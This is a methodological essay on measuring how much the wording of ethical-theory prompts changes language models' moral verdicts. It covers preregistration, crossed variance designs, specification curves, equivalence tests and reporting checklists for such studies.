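### Whether the choices have a best answer

One could object that these counts give bad designs the same weight as good ones. A definition of utilitarianism that considers only one person's pleasure is wrong, so a result that depends on it is no cause for concern. "May she steal it?" is a poor test of whether a model is an act utilitarian. If a competent researcher would reject most of the 2,560 designs, researchers have much less real freedom than the counts imply.

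The objection is partly right. When Baumann and colleagues considered only the seven best models, the share of cases with no real effect in which a researcher could still report a significant one fell from 94.4 to 69.7 per cent. But some of that fall is due to having fewer combinations to choose from.

For other choices, the best option depends on what the design is for. Cummins found that the simulations that ranked people most accurately on belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the two scales. In a framework evaluation, a one-sentence definition is better for learning how a model will respond to ordinary users, and a long one is better for testing whether it can apply a theory precisely. For either purpose, the researcher still has to choose between Kant's theory and Ross's.

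If a choice does have a best answer, the researcher can give the reason before seeing any results. Readers can assess a reason such as "We ask what she should do, because act utilitarianism has no optional acts except in ties." The same reason is less convincing from someone who has already tried both questions, because a reason for the other one would have been just as easy to find. Similarly, Simmons and colleagues found that about 30 psychology papers used different rules for excluding reaction times as "too fast", including cut-offs of 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, any of which could be justified.

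### Preregistration and its limits

Preregistration means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. Vaccaro proposes a version for experiments on language models. Researchers would register the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the sampling settings, the scorer's instructions and the rule for refusals. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they had tried beforehand and whether early results had shaped the hypothesis. They could still include anything they thought of later in the paper, labelled as exploratory.

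*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), a study of how 14 models process moral content, followed a plan of this kind. The researchers finished the plan, the code and the candidate test items before running any model on the new items, and completed the human ratings of those items before looking at any model's output. They marked which analyses they had added later, and for some of these they wrote down in advance how they would interpret each possible outcome.

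A plan helps only if researchers keep to it. *Big little lies* cites an analysis of Cochrane reviews, which summarise medical evidence. In 46.8 per cent of the publications, researchers had made a major change to the outcomes in their protocols. If the plan is public, readers can at least notice such a change.

Preregistration is also harder to enforce in studies of language models. When a psychologist registers a study, the participants haven't yet responded. A released model is already available to everyone, so a researcher can run all twelve analyses in an afternoon, register the one that worked and then pretend to collect the data. Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who wrote that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes a commitment more necessary, because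 expense no longer limits how many analyses a researcher can try. That is a good reason to want a commitment, but it doesn't make one enforceable. Readers still have to trust researchers to disclose their pilot runs, although a false statement is riskier for the researcher than an omission.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering the study for a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher develops the prompts on current models, registers them with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs the study on the first qualifying model to appear. In their data, the median wait from a random registration date would have been about ten days.

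Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in which the true effect was known to be zero, using 11 configurations and 20 models. In one task, a model read a person's food diary for two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The correct answer was the second day about half the time, so a configuration produced a false effect if the model chose the second day in at least 53 per cent of cases. Of the 44 false effects in this task, 32 (73 per cent) disappeared with the next model. In the other task, 17 of 23 disappeared. They also preregistered their own experiment, in which six of seven false effects disappeared.

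With 100 pairs of days, results could easily cross the 53 per cent threshold by chance, and about a quarter of all usable results for this task crossed it. Configurations that had produced a false effect with one model produced one with the next model 27 per cent of the time, hardly more often than any other configuration. Selecting them therefore gained the researcher almost nothing, which is the aim of the protocol. But the test is less informative about configurations with strong and lasting biases, which might well carry over to the next model.

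The protocol could test a general claim, such as that defining a theory improves a model's reasoning more than naming it does, but it can't confirm that a particular existing model leans towards utilitarianism, because the next model may lean differently. For such a claim, a researcher could fix the prompts and scoring, then have someone else write new dilemmas. Gelman and Loken recommend a similar sequence, an exploratory study followed by a preregistered replication. They describe a team that found a large effect of political attitudes on perception and repeated the study with a new sample. The team estimated that the replication had a 99 per cent chance of detecting the effect, but the result was not significant (p = 0.59).

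If a researcher honestly registers a single definition of Kant's theory and finds that models apply it well, the result wasn't selected from several, but another definition might have given a different result. Vaccaro's answer is to register a set of wordings, models and settings, together with a rule for combining the results.

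## How to measure sensitivity to framework wording

Vaccaro's proposal to register a set of wordings doesn't specify which wordings to include, how many to write or how to combine their results. Educational testing has a similar problem, because different examiners can give the same essay different marks. Much of the method below comes from that field.

### A crossed design

A researcher could use the following study to measure how much a utilitarian instruction changes a model's verdicts compared with a deontological one.

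1. Choose variants of each theory, such as act, rule and satisficing utilitarianism on one side and Kant's, Ross's and threshold deontology on the other.
2. Write four paraphrases of each variant and check that they keep its meaning.
3. Write four neutral texts of the same length that have nothing to do with ethics.
4. Choose 30 scenarios in which the theories conflict, and fix one outcome for all of them, such as how often the model picks the option that act utilitarianism recommends.
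5. Combine every text with every scenario and with two question forms, "yes or no" and "no or yes".
6. Run each combination five times, in random order and within one session.

The study uses 24 framework wordings and four neutral texts, so it needs 28 × 30 × 2 × 5 = 8,400 answers from each model.

The design is called crossed because every wording meets every scenario, which apparently was not the case in *MoReBench*.

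The neutral texts control for prompt length, and the rival framework controls for the effect of requesting any ethical theory at all.

### Splitting up the variation

Let y be 1 if an answer picks the utilitarian option and 0 if it doesn't. A simple model of y adds up the influences on it:

y = μ + F + V + P + S + I + e

Here μ is the overall average and the other terms are departures from it.

| Term | What it represents | What makes it average out |
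|---|---|---|
| F, framework | Utilitarian or deontological instructions | Nothing, because this is the effect of interest |
| V, variant within framework | Kant's theory or Ross's | More variants |
| P, paraphrase within variant | One statement of Kant's theory or another | More paraphrases |
| S, scenario | The pharmacist's dilemma or the desert-island promise | Using the same scenarios for both frameworks |
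| I, interactions | A framework or wording that matters more in some scenarios | More scenarios |
| e, run | Chance differences between identical prompts | More of anything, including runs |

With v variants per framework, p paraphrases per variant, s scenarios and r runs, the variance of the gap between the two frameworks is roughly

2 × [σ²(V)/v + σ²(P)/(vp) + σ²(FS)/s + σ²(PS)/(vps) + σ²(e)/(vpsr)]

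Each σ² is the variance due to one influence. FS is the interaction between framework and scenario, and PS is the interaction between paraphrase and scenario. The formula omits the question forms and some smaller interactions. The number of runs appears only in the last term, so adding runs doesn't reduce the other four.

Because y can only be 0 or 1, a logistic version of the model usually fits better. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends models of this type for AI benchmarks in general.

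Some repeated runs of the same prompt are still necessary. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits variation in benchmark results into item difficulty, sensitivity to the prompt and variation between runs. A study that can't separate the last two counts chance differences as prompt sensitivity, so *Brittlebench* treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured how much of the variance in scores on a coding benchmark could be removed by repeating runs. Stable differences between tasks made up 59 to 95 per cent of the variance, depending on the model, so even unlimited reruns could remove at most the remaining 5 to 41 per cent.

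Researchers can't infer the size of the wording effect from studies in other fields. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36 per cent of the variance in the originality of the models' ideas but only 4 per cent in the number of ideas. Framework wording may likewise affect verdicts and reasons to different degrees, so a framework study should analyse them separately.

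Wording can also matter very little. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed a safety benchmark in which other models judged the answers. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5 per cent. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find the sources of variation before spending the budget. In a framework study, the pilot should include at least two scorers.

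### Six wordings

To illustrate how much wording can matter, suppose a researcher writes three utilitarian and three deontological instructions and collects 100 answers to each.

| | First wording | Second wording | Third wording | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian verdicts under utilitarian instructions (%) | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Utilitarian verdicts under deontological instructions (%) | 40 | 55 | 25 | 40 |

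The gap between the means is 30 points. But a researcher who had written only one instruction for each theory could have found a gap of 55 points (80 − 25) or 5 points (60 − 55).

If the researcher pools the answers and treats all 600 as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 3.8 points and the 95 per cent interval runs from 23 to 37. This is a fair summary of how these six instructions differ, but it does not account for how the gap might change with other instructions for the same theories.

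For that, the sample consists of three wordings per theory, not 300 answers. The variance among the utilitarian percentages is 100 and among the deontological ones 225, so the standard error is

√(100/3 + 225/3) ≈ 10.4

Welch's method, which allows the two groups to have different variances, gives about 3.5 degrees of freedom. With so few, the interval extends 2.95 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. It runs from about −1 to 61, so the data are barely compatible with no difference.

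More runs would hardly help. The table shows the projected results of collecting more data, assuming the means and the true differences between wordings stay the same.

| Wordings per theory | Answers per wording | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 10.4 | −1 to 61 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 9.8 | 1 to 59 |
| 6 | 100 | 7.4 | 13 to 47 |
| 12 | 100 | 5.2 | 19 to 41 |

Testing twelve wordings with 100 answers each takes 1,200 answers, compared with 3,000 for three wordings with 1,000 answers each, and gives an interval less than half as wide.

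*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using simulated scores for students' writing. Repeated runs of one prompt on one model agreed almost perfectly, but the reliability of a single score was only 0.74 (out of 1) when other prompts and models were treated as equally acceptable. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while one run of each of four prompts raised it to 0.84.

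A simpler test needs no assumption about how the percentages are distributed. In the example, all three utilitarian wordings score above all three deontological ones. There are 20 ways to assign six scores to the two theories, three to each, and in two of them one theory gets the three highest scores. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is the lowest possible with three wordings per theory. With four per theory, the lowest is 2/70, or about 0.03.

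Collecting more answers without adding wordings can make a study more misleading, because the interval shrinks around the average for the wordings used. Messing showed this with comparisons between chatbots. Once the sample reached 2,000, 95 per cent intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78 per cent of the time.

### When wordings count as a random sample

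The wider interval assumes that the three wordings are a random sample of the wordings the researcher might have used. Researchers don't choose prompts at random, so this assumption needs justification.

The wordings being compared must at least ask for the same thing. Messing requires prompt variants to share the task, answer format and scoring method. In a test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, four variants gave accuracies between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent, and differences between prompts accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance. A fifth variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70 per cent. In a moral evaluation, one faulty paraphrase of Kant could make a model look unstable in the same way.

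The wordings must also differ enough. Kishore points out that near-identical paraphrases hide variation, and suggests using six to ten wordings that two experts have confirmed are equivalent. If one person writes all ten, the wordings will share that person's habits, and the results will apply to that person's way of describing Kant. A better approach is for several people to write instructions independently from the same short account of the theory. The researcher could then draw from the pool at random. This won't reveal a mistake in the account itself, because every wording would repeat it.

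However, researchers choose variants of a theory, such as act and rule utilitarianism, because philosophers discuss them, rather than sampling them at random. If the 80, 70 and 60 per cent in the example came from act, rule and satisficing utilitarianism, their mean would not describe any theory that anyone holds. The researcher should then report a separate gap for each of the three variants, based on several paraphrases. The variant term drops out of the formula, and the conclusion applies only to the variants tested.

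Researchers often disagree about what belongs in the sample. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompting strategies, one of which asks for step-by-step reasoning, as samples from a wider range of strategies. Messing would usually keep these separate, since asking for reasoning may change what the test measures. Messing's caution seems right for moral questions, because in Samway and colleagues' study, reasoning before choosing made models favour larger groups more strongly.

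The same issue arises with test questions. NIST, the US standards institute that published Keller and colleagues' report, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from "generalized accuracy". For wordings, the pooled interval of 23 to 37 corresponds to accuracy on a fixed benchmark, and the interval of −1 to 61 corresponds to generalized accuracy.

### Ranges and rankings

Testing models on many versions of a prompt goes back mainly to two papers, both about tasks with correct answers. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only punctuation, spacing, capital letters and the way prompts numbered their options. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on one task differed by 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. The median difference between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points.

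Sclar and colleagues asked researchers to report this range instead of a single figure. A range is easy to understand, but unlike the standard deviation, it grows with the number of wordings. If wordings vary normally with a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected range is about 17 points for three wordings and 31 for ten. The same model would therefore look less stable in a study that tried ten wordings than in one that tried three.

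In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write an average of more than 200 paraphrases of the instructions for each task, and removed the 10 to 16 per cent that were wrong. Small edits could have opposite effects on closely related models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28 per cent on average but raised that of the bigger Flan-T5-XL by 46 per cent.

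They also examined whether different paraphrases put the models in the same order, using Kendall's W. If m wordings each rank n models, and R is the sum of one model's ranks, then

W = 12 × Σ(R − R̄)² / [m²(n³ − n)]

where R̄ is the average of these sums. W is 1 if all wordings produce the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. Suppose three utilitarian wordings rank models A, B, C and D by how often they give utilitarian verdicts, in the orders ABCD, ABDC and BACD. The rank sums are 4, 5, 10 and 11, and W is 0.82.

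W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder tasks. These numbers are out of date because the main experiments used open models from 2023 or earlier, but later work still uses the idea. *Brittlebench*, Messing, and Kishore all estimate how much of the variance comes from prompts, which neither of the early papers did.

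A framework study could calculate W for each theory. A high value would support a claim such as "model A is more utilitarian than model B" even if the percentages changed a lot. A low value may be harmless when the models are almost tied, because tiny changes can reverse their order.

Mizrahi and colleagues also distinguish a model's average performance over paraphrases from its performance on the best one, which matters to a developer who can choose the prompt. An application test could use both measures. If a model reasons well as an Aristotelian under one wording and badly under the others, it has the ability, but most wordings don't elicit it. The researcher would have to pick the best wording on one set of scenarios and measure the model's performance with it on another, because the highest of several scores is partly due to luck. A leaning test has no best wording because it has no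 correct answers.

### Averaging over question forms

An earlier study, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), averaged over question wordings in moral evaluation. It introduced MoralChoice, a survey of 1,367 scenarios with two possible actions each. The study used three wordings, which asked the model to answer A or B, to repeat the action it preferred, or to say whether it preferred the first action to the second. It used each wording with both orders of the actions, for a total of six question forms.

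The model's final score for an action is a weighted average:

P(action) = Σ w(z) × P(action | z)

Here z is a question form and w(z) is its weight. Scherrer and colleagues gave all six forms equal weight, as Sauter and Schirmer later did. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst chooses the weights and that this choice can change the conclusion. If a model recommends a lie with probability 0.9 under three forms and 0.1 under the other three, equal weights give 0.5. If users asked in the first three ways 80 per cent of the time, weights matching that usage would give 0.74.

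A model that scores 0.9 on one question form and 0.1 on another averages 0.5, and so does an undecided model that scores 0.5 on both. To tell such models apart, Scherrer and colleagues calculate a consistency score, which is 1 minus the average divergence of the separate forms from their mean. The undecided model's consistency score is 1, while the other model's is 0.47 if the divergence is measured in bits. Studies that report an average should always include a measure like this.

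The method works well for paraphrases of one variant, which are supposed to mean the same thing, but it shouldn't be applied to questions that differ in meaning, such as "Should she steal the drug?" and "May she steal the drug?"

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) also averages over six instructions. It uses the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, in which people rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five statements concern making sacrifices to help strangers, and four concern harming some people to help others. The six instructions all begin "Indicate how much you agree or disagree with the following statement" and differ only in the answer scale, with some using words, some using numbers, and some reversing the direction. The benchmark therefore tests sensitivity to the answer format, not to framework wording.

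Reversing the scale is meant to cancel a model's preference for certain numbers. The paper's appendix prints four numbered scales. In the plain one, 7 means "Strongly Agree", and in the other three it means "Strongly Disagree". Two of those three, labelled "inverted numbers" and "inverted agreement and numbers", are word for word the same. With the scales as printed, a model that always replied "6" would score 6, 2, 2 and 2 after conversion, and its average of 3 would suggest slight disagreement with everything. The label "inverted agreement and numbers" suggests that the last scale is misprinted. If 7 meant "Strongly Agree" on that scale in the prompt the researchers used, the numbers were balanced and the average would be 4, the neutral point.

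Marraffini and colleagues also discarded 5 of their 30 measurements because the answers varied too much to reveal a preference. This filter would catch some models of this kind. They chose the cut-off by looking at a histogram.

### Specification curves

Unlike an average, a specification curve shows which choices produced which results. To make one, according to *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026), the researcher defines the set of reasonable analyses, plots their estimates in order of size and marks the decisions behind each one. In the six-wording example, pairing every utilitarian wording with every deontological one gives nine estimates.

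| Gap (points) | Utilitarian wording | Deontological wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Third | Second |
| 15 | Second | Second |
| 20 | Third | First |
| 25 | First | Second |
| 30 | Second | First |
| 35 | Third | Third |
| 40 | First | First |
| 45 | Second | Third |
| 55 | First | Third |

The second deontological wording appears in three of the four smallest gaps, and the third appears in three of the four largest. The researcher would want to reread these two wordings before drawing any conclusions about deontology, since one may describe Ross's theory and the other Kant's.

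All nine gaps are positive, but they are not nine independent pieces of evidence, because they come from only six percentages. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes between focusing on the estimates in such an analysis and focusing on the specifications behind them, and reports that scholars tend to prefer the second. That preference makes sense here, because counting positive gaps would give the six percentages too much weight.

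*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used a specification curve to study how software built around a model affects its safety scores. The main curve had 18 specifications, combining three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways to treat unreadable answers. The paper reports the median, the interquartile range and the number of significant results, and treats another 384 specifications separately as exploratory. A study of framework wording could treat refusals the way this paper treats unreadable answers, counting them in half the specifications and excluding them from the rest.

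Curves become harder to read as the number of choices grows. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) needed six figures to show 960 combinations. A sensible approach is to draw one curve for each variant of a theory, so that differences between theories aren't mistaken for instability.

### Showing that a wording makes no difference

Several studies of moral judgement, including *When Protection Overrides Consequences* and the work of Chandak and colleagues, have found no statistically significant effect of paraphrasing. These results alone don't establish that paraphrasing had no effect, because a small study can miss a large effect. An equivalence test requires positive evidence that any effect is small.

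The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) explains that two results count as equivalent if the 90 per cent confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90 per cent rather than 95 because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level. Suppose the results for two paraphrases of Kant's theory differ by 2 points, with a standard error of 3. The interval runs from about −3 to 7, so the paraphrases count as equivalent with a margin of 10 points but not with a margin of 5, although an ordinary test would find no significant difference between them.

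The margin should depend on the purpose of the study. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to compare a group of similar models, because the gap to the next group was 30 to 48 points. It repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7. A 5-point margin for paraphrases seems reasonable if the gap between utilitarian and deontological instructions is 30 points, but it is far too wide if that gap is 6 points.

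Marraffini and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether 90 new statements produced the same ratings as the original nine, to within 1 point on the seven-point scale. They report that every comparison passed, but their results show that only 17 of 18 did. The exception is Falcon-7B, whose average agreement with harming some to help others was 3.89 on the original statements and 4.69 on the new ones (p = 0.14).

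The margin of almost a point is also wider than some differences the paper treats as findings. Claude 3 Opus scored 3.13 on helping strangers and the general public scored 3.65, a difference the paper reports as highly significant. If half a point separates a model from the public, the two sets of statements are not interchangeable.

After seeing their results, some researchers calculate the smallest equivalence margin the data would support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this but describes the figures as limits on how large an effect could be, not as proof of equivalence. Where the limit is wide, the paper calls the result inconclusive.

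Averaging across scenarios can also hide effects that cancel out. If a paraphrase raises utilitarian verdicts by 20 points in half the scenarios and lowers them by 20 in the other half, the average difference is zero. The interaction between paraphrase and scenario would show this variation, so a researcher should check it before declaring two wordings equivalent.

### Two studies to build on

No published study seems to have used the full design for ethical frameworks, but two have used parts of it. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models 307 dilemmas, each with four options. Two were the original choices, one was a compromise and one changed the terms of the conflict, for example by involving someone new. The standard prompt told models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and likely to help resolve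 the conflict. The researchers suspected that these criteria favoured the two added options, so they tried four other prompts on 12 models.

| Criteria in the prompt | Added options chosen, average of 12 models (%) | Lowest and highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics, feasibility and conflict resolution (standard) | 58 | 47 and 66 |
| None (neutral) | 49 | 39 and 64 |
| Ethics only | 52 | 41 and 69 |
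| Ethics and feasibility | 57 | 47 and 68 |
| Conflict resolution | 60 | 50 and 69 |

All 12 models chose the added options less often under the neutral prompt than under the standard one. The models' ranking changed much less than the percentages. Kendall's W across the five prompts, calculated from the published rates, is 0.89. The main exception is GPT-4o, which ranked seventh under the neutral prompt and last when the prompt mentioned only ethics.

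These prompts are substantive variants, because weighing feasibility can justify a different choice. The results show that models respond to the criteria, but not how they respond to different wordings of the same criteria.

The main experiment used five differently phrased templates, but the researchers took a majority vote over them, which hides disagreement. A model that chose the compromise under three templates counts the same as one that chose it under all five. The researchers also shuffled the options for each template, so a disagreement could come from the phrasing or the order of the options.

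A researcher could adapt the study to frameworks by replacing the criteria with act utilitarianism, rule utilitarianism, Kant's theory and Ross's theory, keeping the neutral prompt, and writing several paraphrases of each. The researcher should publish the votes separately.

The other study comes closer to the variance model. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models answer a 30-question moral survey while playing 100 characters. Each model answered each question ten times per character, on a scale from 0 to 5. This allowed the researchers to separate two kinds of variation:

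- Robustness is 1 divided by the average standard deviation between repeated answers by the same character.
- Susceptibility is the standard deviation between the characters' average answers to a question, averaged over the questions.

Robustness varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 108, meaning its repeated answers had an average standard deviation of about 0.01 points, while DeepSeek V3 scored 3.3, or about 0.3 points. Susceptibility ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04 points and had almost no correlation with robustness (−0.03), so the consistency of a model's repeated answers barely predicts how far a new character will change them. Robustness also depends on the temperature and becomes infinite when a model always gives the same answer, so researchers can compare it only between tests with the same settings.

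If frameworks replaced characters, susceptibility would measure how much the instructions change a model's answers. But Costa and colleagues described each character in only one way, so their figure combines the effect of the character with the effect of the description's wording. A framework study would need a third measure, the variation in answers between paraphrases of the same framework variant. If a model follows theories well, its answers should vary a lot between frameworks and little between paraphrases.

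Yes-or-no verdicts would also require a correction for chance that the survey hardly needs. If a model approves of the theft half the time, a percentage based on ten runs has a standard error of 16 points, so three perfectly equivalent paraphrases could easily seem to differ. The researcher can estimate the real variance between paraphrases by subtracting the chance part:

variance between paraphrases ≈ observed variance of their averages − variance between runs / number of runs

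For DeepSeek V3's survey answers, the same correction would lower the variance between characters by only about 2 per cent.

The paraphrase level is the most likely to change the ranking of the models. The two Claude models in the study were by far the most robust when identical prompts were repeated, but a later Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, had the largest gap between two paraphrases in Libert and colleagues' simulations.

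## What a report should contain

Few studies will use the full crossed design, and many conclusions don't require it. The more researchers want to conclude, the more they have to vary and report. The table lists four conclusions about the pharmacist's dilemma, from weakest to strongest. Each one also requires everything in the rows above it.

| Conclusion | What to vary | What to report |
|---|---|---|
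| With this prompt, the model usually recommends the theft | Nothing, but repeat the run | Full text of the prompt, system prompt and scorer's instructions; model version, settings, date, number of runs and refusals |
| Given this definition of act utilitarianism, the model usually recommends the theft | Paraphrases of the definition | Who checked that they mean the same, and the result for each |
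| As a utilitarian, the model usually recommends the theft | Defensible versions of the theory, such as act, rule and satisficing utilitarianism | Reasons for choosing these versions, and the result for each |
| The model leans towards utilitarianism | Questions, scenarios, scorers and dates | How far each of these moved the result |

In a leaning test, the paraphrases and versions of the theory belong in the scorer's instructions. A conclusion about dilemmas in general, in any row, also requires testing other dilemmas besides the pharmacist's.

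Suppose a researcher gives a model 30 dilemmas with three paraphrases of one definition of Kant's theory, and then with three paraphrases of one definition of act utilitarianism. A scorer marks the answers out of 100, using separate criteria for each theory. The Kantian averages are 78, 80 and 82, and the utilitarian ones are 70, 71 and 75. An overstated conclusion would be:

> The model is better at deontological reasoning than at consequentialist reasoning.

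A well-worded one would be:

> The model averaged 80 on our Kantian criteria when given our definition of Kant's theory, and 72 on our utilitarian criteria when given our definition of act utilitarianism. All three Kantian paraphrases gave higher scores than any of the three utilitarian ones. We tested no other versions of either theory, and our utilitarian criteria may be stricter than our Kantian ones.

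The first conclusion generalizes from two definitions to two families of theories, and it attributes the whole gap to the model. The second conclusion is longer, but another researcher could check every part of it.

### Recommendations from studies of dilemmas

Besides preregistration, Himmelreich recommends testing several prompts, collecting data on several dates, logging the system fingerprint, analysing refusals instead of dropping them, and distinguishing safety behaviour from moral judgement. These five recommendations mostly concern claims about a model's leaning. The fingerprint is a code that OpenAI's system returns with each answer to identify the set-up that produced it. Himmelreich had not recorded it himself.

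The last recommendation is the most debatable, because declining to tell someone to kill could itself be a moral stance. Himmelreich replies that GPT-4o often discussed the dilemma at length after apologising, and that its refusal rate on an identical prompt changed within days. This is good evidence about GPT-4o, but it wouldn't settle whether refusals are safety behaviour in a model that always refused and gave a moral reason. A report should therefore describe what the refusals contain before classifying them as safety behaviour.

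Himmelreich's own conclusion goes a little further than these standards allow. He writes that his data point to a utilitarian "default", since the models recommend the utilitarian choice under many prompts. "A default towards pulling the lever" would fit the evidence better, because this pattern comes from the trolley problem, and GPT-4o never gave the utilitarian answer in the footbridge case. He also acknowledges as a limitation that trolley verdicts may not measure utilitarian commitments.

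Oh and Demberg call on researchers to test and report results for a variety of prompts, and to balance which option comes first. Other researchers could also copy their control, which used the same format as the dilemmas to give models easy choices between killing people and sparing them. Averaged over eight prompts with the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2", Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare people 99 per cent of the time and Llama 2 7B about 90 per cent. With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", the figures were 94 and 51 per cent.

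Llama 2 7B was therefore close to guessing under the second set of labels even when the answer was obvious, so its answers to dilemmas in that format are not evidence of a moral leaning. A framework study could include a few cases in which every version of a theory implies the same verdict. If a model fails those, the researcher should fix the format before interpreting the other results.

### Proposals for testing moral competence

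Other researchers want to change what moral evaluations measure. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues set out how to test whether a model is morally competent. As co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, explains in the UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, a model performs well if its answers are morally appropriate, but it is competent only if it bases them on morally relevant considerations. May and his co-authors recommend using questions that models haven't seen before, presenting each scenario in several wordings and formats, and changing details, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually acceptable if it is part of a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference.

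However, which details are relevant can depend on the theory. For someone as strict about lying as Kant, the surprise party is as irrelevant as the day of the week. A researcher who adapts this test to frameworks has to specify the version of each theory first, and then decide for each version which changes are relevant.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models. Fifty-two compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowd workers. Only 13 tested whether prompts could steer a model towards a different moral outlook, and none investigated whether the reasons a model gave were the basis of its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues argue that most complex moral questions have no single correct answer on which reasonable people must agree. They would instead assess whether a model's verdicts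 fall within an acceptable range, whether it gives adequate reasons, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are reasonable. They also recommend evaluating reasoning under a range of moral theories, because there is no definitive way to choose among them.

Their objection to correct answers applies more to leaning tests than to application tests. If a prompt defines act utilitarianism and states the consequences of each option, a model that recommends the option with less total well-being has made a mistake, even if reasonable people disagree about the theory. Researchers can therefore score application tests for correctness, provided the definition is precise enough to determine the correct answer.

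*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) divides moral competence into five skills: noticing the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgement and recognising what information is missing. On 12 published scenarios, people who compared the answers rated six models at least as good as members of the public at every skill. On 12 new scenarios, which hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people at noticing those features.

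The new scenarios were both unpublished and more cluttered, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the reversal. It still gives researchers a reason to report how much of the moral analysis the prompt already contains. If a prompt states that the pharmacist has a duty not to steal, the answer can't show whether the model would have noticed that duty on its own.

### What the general checklists leave out

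Several groups have written reporting standards for research with language models. The broadest for the behavioural and social sciences is *GUIDE-LLM*, which Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) introduced in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. They began with 29 possible items and put a revised list to a panel of 80 experts. Each of the 14 items in the final checklist received more than two thirds of the vote.

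Two of the 14 items concern prompts. Researchers should report the exact text, including any examples and system-wide instructions given to the model. They should also describe how they revised the prompts and whether they did so in response to interim results. This would reveal some of the discarded drafts that papers usually leave out. If a second model scores the answers, researchers should report the same details for its prompts.

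A researcher could satisfy all 14 items and still publish the overstated conclusion about deontological reasoning. No item requires researchers to test a second wording, state which version of a theory the prompt defines, or explain why they chose that version. The rationale for a prompt's design and the risk that test materials were in the training data are optional items. The closest core item is human validation, which Feuerriegel and colleagues recommend partly to check that a model's responses reflect what the researcher wants to measure. But if the human reviewers use the researcher's definition of Kant's theory, they will approve labels that depend on that definition.

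These omissions are understandable in a checklist for fields from psychology to political science. Many of the experts wanted it short, and Feuerriegel and colleagues report that papers often omit even exact prompts and model versions. The checklist can also reveal gaps in reporting. The completed checklist for *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) shows that the models' sizes weren't reported and that the model names used might later refer to something else.

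The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) are stricter about templates. They require researchers to report every prompt and, for a template, to give filled-in examples and specify which parts change. Filled-in examples would have shown whether Ding and colleagues' trolley prompts contained only a theory's name or also a description of it.

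In a survey of 89 people for *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026), 69 per cent considered it essential to include the full prompt, but only 44 per cent considered it essential to use several variations. For most claims about an ethical framework, both are essential, because researchers can't separate the effect of the theory from the effect of its wording if they test only one prompt.

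### The cost of many wordings

Meeting these requirements rarely takes too much computing time. Himmelreich's replication of the original prompts took 8,000 requests (1,000 for each of four models and two dilemmas). He learned more from testing four prompt variants 100 times each, which took 3,200. One hundred runs give a margin of error of up to 10 points, which is small enough to detect the differences of 69 points or more that he observed, but not a difference of five.

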